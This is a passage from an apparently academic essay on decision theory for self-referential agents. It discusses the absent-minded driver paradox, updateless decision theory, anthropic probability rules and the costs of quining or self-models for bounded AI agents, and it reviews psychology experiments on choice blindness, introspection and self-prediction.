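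The driver's answer also depends on when he applies the axiom. Aumann and colleagues' driver keeps $y$ fixed while he tries out values of $x$, and checks that $x=y$ only for his final answer. If he kept $x=y$ throughout, as the agent did with the copy premise in the prisoner's dilemma, he would repeat the calculations that gave 1/3 and 0.53.

Without the axiom, the two symbols allow solutions that no absent-minded driver could carry out. Itzhak Gilboa treats the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may reach the first junction. If one always exits and the other always continues, they get home half the time, for an average payoff of 2. A single driver can't do this, because he would have to know which agent he was. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) builds the axiom into its diagrams by giving an absent-minded agent one decision rule with arrows to two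 decisions. A merely forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision.

### One program, called twice

An updateless agent, which chooses what its program should return, needs neither symbol. Dai represents the trip by a world program that calls the driver's program, $S$, up to twice. In slightly shortened form:

```python
def trip(i, j):
    if S(i) == "exit":
        return 0
    if S(j) == "exit":
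        return 4
    return 1
```

The inputs `i` and `j` are random numbers, which let $S$ make random choices. $S$ knows this code but can't tell which call it is answering. It looks for the rule that gives the highest average payoff over all pairs of inputs.

Suppose each input is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and $S$ exits only on 0. Of the nine possible pairs of inputs, three lead to an exit at the first junction, two to an exit at the second, and four to the motel. The average payoff is (3 × 0 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 1)/9 = 4/3. Exiting on two of the three inputs or never exiting gives an average of 1, and always exiting gives 0. So $S$ exits on one input in three, which is the best plan.

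This calculation doesn't use the probability of 0.6, so the driver can't misuse it. The problem also involves no predictor, and as the wiki entry *absent minded driver dilemma* points out, any difficulty comes from the driver himself. Dai isn't fully satisfied, though, because the method doesn't give the probability that the driver is at the first junction. The driver may need that probability for something else, such as a bet on where he is.

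Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a similar program in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, and add a test. Each time the program calculates what to do at a junction, the driver can type Y to accept the answer or N to replace the program with one that continues with probability $p^*$ from then on. If the program gives the best plan and the driver assumes that he typed Y at any earlier junction, N looks better for some values of $p^*$. With $p^*=1/3$, for example, he again compares an expected payoff of 1.8 for N with 1.6 for Y.

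An updateless agent passes this test if it treats the typed letter as part of its program's output. If its program types N, it does so at the first junction, and the whole trip is worth $4p^*-3(p^*)^2$. This is never more than 4/3, so the agent types Y.

### When several answers are stable

In the original problem, the driver with two symbols and the updateless agent reach the same answer. They can disagree if the payoffs are different. As an illustration, suppose that exiting at the first junction is worth 2, exiting at the second is worth 0, and never exiting is worth 3. The average payoff of a plan is now $2(1-p)+3p^2$, and three plans pass Aumann and colleagues' test:

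| Probability of continuing | Probability of being at the first junction | Value of exiting here | Value of continuing here | Average payoff of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the driver expects to exit at the other junction, continuing here would earn him nothing, so he exits. A driver with this habit gets 2 on every trip and never finds a reason to change. The updateless agent compares the average payoffs of whole plans, always continues, and gets 3.

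Aumann and colleagues accept that their test can admit inferior plans. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as saying that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his actions only at the planning stage. A driver who chose his plan in the bar would have chosen to continue, and would also find no reason to change that plan. The difficulty is greater for an agent that starts thinking only when it reaches a junction, or that has forgotten its plan.

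The test can also rule out every fixed plan, as it does with the original payoffs when the driver cannot choose at random. A driver who expects to continue at the other junction should exit here, and one who expects to exit there should continue here, so neither plan is stable. The updateless agent compares a payoff of 1 for continuing with 0 for exiting, and continues.

The axiom $x=y$ doesn't help if the two decisions look different. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. Suppose the payoff is 3 for R then r, 2 for L then l, and 0 otherwise. An agent that expects to choose l should choose L, and an agent that believes it chose L should choose l, so it can choose L and l and get only 2. To avoid this, it needs to compare pairs of choices, as Dai's second version of updateless decision theory does by choosing a whole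 policy.

### What the driver controls

Researchers disagree mainly about whether the driver can plan in advance and how much of his later behaviour he can control from a junction. Battigalli (1997) holds that he controls his present action and what he would do in situations his plan wouldn't lead to, but not what he will do later while following the plan. Joseph Halpern assumes that the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify, because a driver who wants to change the plan might infer that he hasn't yet had the chance and so is at the first junction, but a driver who is content with the plan could be at either one.

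Both replies again give a 2/3 probability of continuing, as does Gilboa's if the two agents behave alike. Barton Lipman also describes a driver who assumes that any new plan will apply now and at every later junction, which again gives 4/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein don't think there is one correct reading. Their original paper called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. Aumann and colleagues objected that a driver could control the other junction only by a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein answered that it would be just as mysterious if the driver's changing his mind now were no evidence of what he would do later in identical circumstances.

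For an agent that runs on a program, whether a change at one junction also occurs at the other depends on what causes it. If the agent's reasoning leads it to a new probability, the same reasoning would lead it to that probability at the other junction. If a random fault changes one action, the other action may be unaffected. Holding $y$, the probability at the other junction, fixed is therefore a poor description of an agent changing its mind, though it does work as a test of a plan the agent already has.

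Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* describes a case in which the best plan fails the test. It changes what the driver can tell about his position, so that his possible situations no longer divide into separate groups within which he can't tell one from another. Board also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

### Matching beliefs about location to a decision rule

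Later work explains why some of the driver's calculations succeed and others fail. A decision rule must be paired with a suitable rule for assigning probabilities to one's own location. Philosophers usually discuss such rules using the *Sleeping Beauty problem*, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't remember any earlier waking. *Thirders* say she should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because one in three wakings follows heads, while *halfers* say she should keep it at 1/2.

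*Generalised thirding* counts how often the driver reaches each junction, which gives a probability of 0.6. *Generalised double halving* gives each complete trip its original probability, however many junctions it contains. Tewolde and colleagues pair the thirding rule with causal decision theory, which holds the action at the other junction fixed, and the halving rule with evidential decision theory, which changes both actions together. The best plan is stable under either pairing.

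| How the driver evaluates a new probability | Probability he settles on | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Changes both junctions, keeps $\alpha=0.6$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Changes both junctions, $\alpha=1/(1+p)$ (evidential, thirding) | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Changes this junction only, $\alpha=0.6$ (causal, thirding) | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Changes both junctions, counts each trip once (evidential, halving) | 2/3 | 4/3 |

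The other pairings can lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that we can offer Beauty at each waking. It pays her \$1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her \$1 if it landed tails. A causal halfer expects to gain 5 cents, so she accepts. But she accepts twice after tails, so she loses 45 cents on average. An evidential halfer refuses because she realises that accepting now means accepting at every waking. A causal thirder refuses because she considers heads less likely.

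An evidential thirder counts the second waking twice, once in her probability and once in her payoff. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), choosing Left pays 5 after heads, and choosing Right pays 2 at each of the two wakings after tails. On average, Left earns 2.5 and Right earns 2. The thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, so she chooses Right. The same paper shows that an evidential halfer can also go wrong if her choice is evidence about what she does in other, slightly different situations.

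Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is *NP-hard*, even when all the decisions look alike and no path contains more than three steps. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Stable plans for a causal thirder correspond to points where a standard condition for a maximum holds, so the agent can look for a stable plan by making small improvements. With the payoffs of 2, 0 and 3, however, a driver who starts out continuing with probability below 1/3 will improve his plan until he always exits.

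Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the causal approach to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the player, and she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player. Taking one box puts \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if she is the simulation and costs her \$1,000 if she is real, so even a causal agent expects it to be worth \$499,500 more than taking both. In terms of basic symbols, $A_{now}$ may refer to the prediction or to the real choice, but not to both at once.

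The probability changes if the predictor is less accurate. If it is right 75 per cent of the time, the player can suppose that it fills the box at random half the time and simulates her the other half. Thirding then gives a probability of 1/3 that she is the simulation, and taking one box is worth about \$332,700 more than taking both.

Cooper and colleagues show that a generalised form of thirding makes the best policy stable for a causal agent whenever the others' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can make the others' behaviour jump, then in some cases no reasonable rule for self-location makes the best policy stable.

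## What each approach costs and whether minds work that way

A bounded agent that uses memory and computing time to represent itself has less for other tasks, such as storing the one bit that the absent-minded driver lacked. Besides quining and basic symbols, it could use a *learned self-model*, which predicts its actions from its past ones. There seems to be no published comparison of the resources each approach needs, so the entries below are inferences from how each one works.

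| | Quining | Basic symbols with axioms | Learned self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A second copy of the program | One sentence per axiom, plus the latest records | Counters or weights |
| Computing time | Little to get the text, possibly a great deal to find out what it implies | A few inferences, plus renaming at each step | A small update after each action |
| What the designer supplies | A model of the world and a location axiom | Every axiom, including one about the agent's later behaviour | The possible behaviours and their starting weights |
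| Copies of the agent | Finds them if it can prove that they match | Needs a copy axiom | Learns how often they have matched |
| Changes to the agent | Allows for them if the stored text is up to date | Misses them until something corrects the axiom | Notices them gradually |
| Typical error | Runs out of time, or relies on a misleading proof | Acts on an axiom that is false or out of date | Misjudges acts it has never tried |

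### The cost of source code

An agent needs little memory to store its own code. In the Python program that printed its own length, the line with the stored text takes up 67 of the 124 characters, so quining slightly more than doubles the program's length. The sketch of the three-day agent has about 600 characters, so a second copy needs about 4,800 bits at eight bits per character. The copy doesn't grow as the agent remembers more, and an agent that can read its own file doesn't need it.

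Working out what the code implies can take far more computation. On day 1, the three-day agent runs `policy` 29 times if it doesn't save its answers, and 9 times if it stores 8 later actions. Saving answers helps this much only because the agent's later choices depend on so little. If they depended on everything it had seen and done since the first day, it would have to consider 262,144 combinations for day 10 alone. An agent that searches for proofs can't work out in advance how much computation it will need, because some truths about its code have no proof.

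Besides the agent's code, the designer has to supply a model of the world and a location axiom that connects the program to a machine. In the discussion of *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy says that updateless decision theory takes and returns a finite number of bits, whereas a realistic AI has continuous streams of input and output. She thinks such an AI would have to take a formal specification of its own hardware into account.

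In return, the agent can recognise its copies without being given a premise about them, though in the anti-Newcomb problem it also counts a simulation as itself when it would do better not to. It can also allow for changes to its program, but only if they appear in its stored text, because a quine reads that text rather than the running code. If a fault alters `policy` but not the stored text, the agent will predict what its old program would have done.

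### The cost of axioms and counters

The three-day agent with basic symbols needs four bridging axioms: sensory, memory, motor and succession. It would need a fifth if its world contained a copy of it. It also needs an assumption about $A_{next}$ and the values $V(0)$ and $V(1)$. The sensory, memory and motor axioms each match two values with two others, which takes a 2-bit table per axiom. The succession axiom needs no table, because the agent follows it by renaming its symbols overnight. The assumption about $A_{next}$ gives an action for each of four combinations of today's action and tomorrow's signal, so it takes 4 bits. Each value of $V$, stored in tenths of a point, fits in 6 bits. The total is 6 + 4 + 12 = 22 bits, not counting the machinery that applies the axioms.

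The agent considers four combinations of an act and a signal on day 1, and two acts on each later day. On each of the two nights it rewrites one sentence, replacing $A_{now}$ with $A_{past}$. An agent with 500 sentences about its present action would have to rewrite all 500 at every step, unless it stored them with dates, as Lespérance and Levesque suggest.

The symbols take so little computation partly because someone else has already worked out the values of $V$. A ten-day game needs 16 of them, two for each day from the third to the tenth. The agent can also lose points by relying on an outdated assumption. If someone changes the program so that it always repeats its first action, the agent still picks 0 whenever a game starts with a signal of 0, and loses an expected 2.4 points each time.

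An agent with two counters for its past behaviour uses 20 bits, and adds 1 to a counter after each game. Its designer has to tell it which behaviours to count and give it a memory axiom, but doesn't have to know how it will behave. It takes 2 or 20 games to adapt to the same change, and loses 4.8 or 48 points, depending on how long it has been counting. If it kept only its last ten results, it would use 10 bits and adapt within four games, but chance results would change its mind more often.

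Counters can also track how often another player has matched the agent's action, but not whether that player would still match if the agent chose differently. They contain no information about actions the agent avoids, such as the islander's swim.

### Deciding without one's source code

Holding its own code demands little of an agent, but people can't do it because they have no way of obtaining theirs. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy asks which decision theory agents that can't obtain their own code should use. Dai had asked the same about people, and suspected that quining might be only a stopgap even for AIs. He thought a full solution might need to translate an outside description of an agent into what being that agent feels like from the inside. "I choose A" would then mean that everything with my experiences and memories chooses A.

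One objection was that two people with all the same experiences and memories could still act differently if something hidden in one person's brain made him defect. The suggested remedy was to consider the line of reasoning instead of the person. Before relying on an argument for defecting, you would ask whether the other player would also think of it and find it convincing. This is a little like quining, because the argument has to refer to a copy of itself in someone else's mind.

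For example, two friends lose each other in a railway station and their phones are dead. Each reasons that the clock is the obvious place to meet and that the other will realise this too, so they should both go there. This reasoning is self-referential, but neither friend needs to know how a brain works to follow it.

A commenter replied that this only treats the line of reasoning as a smaller agent, which must still know itself perfectly or take a description of itself on faith. That seems right, but the smaller agent is much easier to describe, since the friends' whole argument fits in a sentence. The more serious problem is that an argument may not control what the person does. Someone with the hidden fault could follow the reasoning, agree with it and defect anyway. In terms of basic symbols, the two players' conclusions would match, as the copy axiom requires, but the motor axiom would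 fail for one of them.

Another participant suggested that people can recognise themselves from a rough self-model because evolution gave them a simple notion of "me". This works as long as nothing strange happens, but an agent surrounded by near-copies needs an exact specification to tell which one it controls. People hardly ever meet near-copies of themselves, so their success with a rough self-model is weak evidence that one would be enough for a program that anyone can copy. People may also predict themselves roughly, for instance by imagining what a reasonable person would say in a conversation they expect to have.

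Some researchers use quining without claiming that real agents have to. A commenter on Kosoy's post explained that quining lets researchers apply provability logic, which has fast methods for calculating what agents will do, and called this logic "a good lamppost under which we can search for keys". This is a fair defence of quining as a research tool, but it does not answer Kosoy's question.

The brain may use a self-model that the person can't describe, and research on movement gives some reason to think it does. So the fact that people can't report their source code doesn't show that their brains contain no such model.

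### Copies of motor commands

When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it is thought to also make a copy of the command, called an *efference copy*. A *forward model* uses the copy to predict what the movement will feel like. If the sensation matches the prediction, it feels weaker, which would explain why people can't tickle themselves. According to *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation*, this weakening fades as a touch comes later or farther away than predicted. The brain's electrical response to a sound is also generally smaller if the person produced it than if the same sound came from outside, according to *Sensory Attenuation of Auditory P2 Responses*.

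Like $A_{now}$, an efference copy stands for the present action without describing the process that chose it. The forward model works like a motor axiom, since it links the command to its consequences. But the copy exists only once the brain has issued a command, whereas an agent also needs $A_{now}$ earlier, while it compares the consequences of different acts. These experiments don't test how people represent acts they are still considering.

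It is also uncertain how much of the weakening depends on efference copies. People can usually predict the sounds they make, and predictable sounds might produce smaller responses whoever makes them. Seidel and Bellebaum (2025), in *Conflicting Motor Plans and Sensory Attenuation*, tried to separate these explanations with eye movements. Participants produced sounds by looking either towards a target or away from it. To look away, they had to suppress an automatic glance at the target. That glance probably has its own efference copy, which might conflict with the copy for looking away. The brain's responses changed differently for the two movements as the experiment went on.

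This gives some support to a role for movement commands but doesn't rule out general prediction. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* argues that the simple picture leaves out other influences, such as how predictable the timing is and whether the person controls it. *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* also describes findings that challenge the forward model. So people treat the results of their own present actions differently, but the brain might do this with a copy of the command, a learned expectation or both.

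### Remembering what one chose

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show that people hardly consult their memory of their own past choices. They showed 120 students pairs of photographs of women, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials they used a magician's trick to hand over the other photograph. According to UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence*, participants detected only 13 per cent of the switches immediately and mentioned about another 10 per cent later. In the remaining cases they explained a choice they hadn't made. The effect became known as *choice blindness*.

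*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised replication with 32 people in Singapore, found a similar figure. Participants immediately reported 16.9 per cent of 160 switches. When the researchers asked afterwards about problems with the task, more people mentioned the switches, which brought the share who had reported at least one to three quarters. Some of them had evidently noticed something without mentioning it at first.

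Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured how often this happens. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a screen and switched the chosen picture on 8 of 30 trials. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the switches while explaining their choices. The researchers then told them about the switches and asked them to pick out the pairs involved. Participants identified 83 per cent of the switches they hadn't mentioned, and wrongly picked only about 3 per cent of the other pairs.

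A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white faces like those in the original study. Participants mentioned 60 per cent of the switches during the task. They later identified only 29 per cent of the rest, and wrongly identified 9 per cent of the unswitched pairs as switched. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the unreported switches in the two experiments. That estimate comes mostly from the colour photographs, which account for 115 of the 135 cases. The evidence that people noticed switches without reporting them is much weaker for the faces, which are closer to Johansson's study.

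Participants' pupils also widened more after a switch, including switches they didn't mention. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as surprise. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect and attributed it to mental effort without awareness, and pupil size alone can't show which explanation is right.

The participants' reasons for not reporting switches are perhaps more informative. Of 13 people who had reported some switches but not others, 11 said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, and 7 said they had suspected an error in the experiment. Of the 10 who reported none, 9 had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. An agent with basic symbols could describe the same possibilities. If its record lists $A_{past}$ as the left picture and the screen shows the right one, the record could be wrong, the hand could have pressed the wrong key, or the screen could be wrong.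 Someone who suspects they pressed the wrong key trusts the record of the choice and doubts the motor axiom.

The social setting and what people look at also affect the result. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more switches if the experimenter seemed less reliable. The 60 participants in an experiment in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* detected 34 per cent of switches between neutral faces but only 18 per cent between sad ones.

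People therefore seem to remember many of their recent choices, but they will sometimes give up or hide that knowledge when the evidence contradicts it. None of these experiments can show what form the memory takes. A participant might have stored something like "I chose the left one", or might only find one picture more familiar and infer the choice from that.

### Knowing why one chose

Remembering a choice is easier than knowing what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby in a shop which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

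This shows that people can miss an influence on their choice, but it doesn't show where their explanations come from. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies is better evidence on that point. In it, 152 students read a distressing scene from a novel, either complete or with certain passages removed. Removing a description of a baby's messy crib made no measurable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it expected almost the same effect. The readers could therefore have based their explanation on a general theory about what affects people, without observing their own minds.

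Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that some other factor may have mattered more. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their results don't show that people could never observe their own reasoning, for example if someone interrupted them partway through and told them to pay attention.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared the stockings and chose the pair that felt smoothest, even if she doesn't know why the last pair felt that way. Similarly, a bounded agent could use a correct record of one comparison to plan a later one without knowing everything that affected the first.

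People can report the causes of their choices much more accurately when those causes are among the things they deliberately consider. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine features, such as a home's size or its kitchen. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The 147 decision scientists surveyed had predicted only 0.44 for homes.

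About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report accurately. When these people were excluded, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate in describing their method, such as whether they had ignored minor features. Between 35 and 47 per cent described it completely correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

These people might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the same choices to other people and paid them for accurate guesses. The observers' average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the original participants weren't paid for accuracy. So people seem to know something about their own choices that others can't see. But Morris and colleagues had told the original participants at the start to pay attention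 to how they chose, which shoppers rarely do.

A set of weights is a small part of a person's policy, so of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people can describe their own dynamics. But they might report the weights without reading them off a stored description, for example by remembering that they kept thinking about the kitchen and concluding that it mattered.

Memory for past beliefs can be worse than memory for past choices. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views and then gave their opinions. Students who felt free to refuse moved towards the view in their essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Students who hadn't changed their minds remembered correctly. An agent that stored only $P_{now}$ and overwrote it after each update would make the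 same mistake, but so would a person who had stored the old opinion and failed to retrieve it.

### Predicting what one will do

People describe their own past choices better than observers do, but this advantage seems to disappear when they predict future ones. In a 2000 study by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, described in The Psychologist, 90 per cent of the eligible students in a psychology class said they would vote in a coming US presidential election. Other students, who had a few facts about each person, such as their interest in the election, predicted that 67 per cent would. In fact, 61 per cent voted.

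Politeness could explain part of the gap, since people know they are supposed to vote, but it can't explain errors in the other direction. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared what people told telephone interviewers with official voting records. In the working-paper version, which covers 29,403 people and three elections, they report that between 29 and 56 per cent of those who said they wouldn't vote actually voted.

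Past voting predicted turnout much better than people's own forecasts did. People had not forgotten their past, since their memory of a single earlier election predicted their behaviour as well as their forecast did. In effect, they had a record of their own behaviour and made poor use of it. Harvard Kennedy School describes research in which untrained callers guessed over the telephone who would vote. Their guesses improved on people's own predictions, apparently because the callers could hear uncertainty or deception in the voice.

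These results count against Hájek's suggestion, taken from Joyce, that an agent's will gives it better evidence about its choice than an observer has. They don't refute it, because Hájek was discussing a choice the agent is making now, and the voters were talking about a later day. Someone who intends to vote next week may know that intention and still be wrong about $A_{next}$.

*On the psychology of self-prediction* lists cases similar to voting, in which people are optimistic about giving to charity, donating blood and looking after their health. One explanation it offers is that people take an "inside approach", which roughly means that they think about the plan they have in mind and too little about how such plans usually turn out. In terms of basic symbols, they seem to assume that $A_{next}$ will be whatever they now intend. But a person who imagined election day in detail and left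 out the rain and the queue would make the same prediction, so the error doesn't show which method people use.

People also believe that their own future decisions are less predictable than other people's. In a replication reported in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, participants gave their own future decisions an average predictability rating of 2.93, while a separate group gave the future decisions of people close to them an average of 3.38. Ratings of past decisions did not clearly differ. This fits Price's view that an agent can't treat its own choice as one more thing to forecast. But the study measured beliefs about predictability, and the voting records suggest that such beliefs can be wrong.

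### Whether a decision theory has to fit people

A supporter of quining could accept all of this evidence and deny that it matters, because decision theory is about how an agent should choose. People's habits don't settle that, just as common mistakes in arithmetic don't change the value of 17 × 6. If the best agents would reason from their source code, the fact that voters and shoppers don't is no objection.

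This is a good reply if the question is which choice is best. The three-day agent should pick 0 when its later selves will choose optimally, no matter how many people would pick 1. But quining is a method for finding the best choice, and recommending it doesn't help an agent that can't get its own code. Russell and Subramanian treat computing power in the same way when they look for the best program that a given machine can run.

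By that standard, voters' overestimates of their own turnout matter less than their lack of access to their source code. They could correct the overestimates by looking at their own past, so a theory of how they should decide can count their optimism as a mistake. They can't get their source code by trying harder, so a theory meant for them has to do without it. Neither fact is an objection to quining for a robot whose designer gives it a copy of its program.
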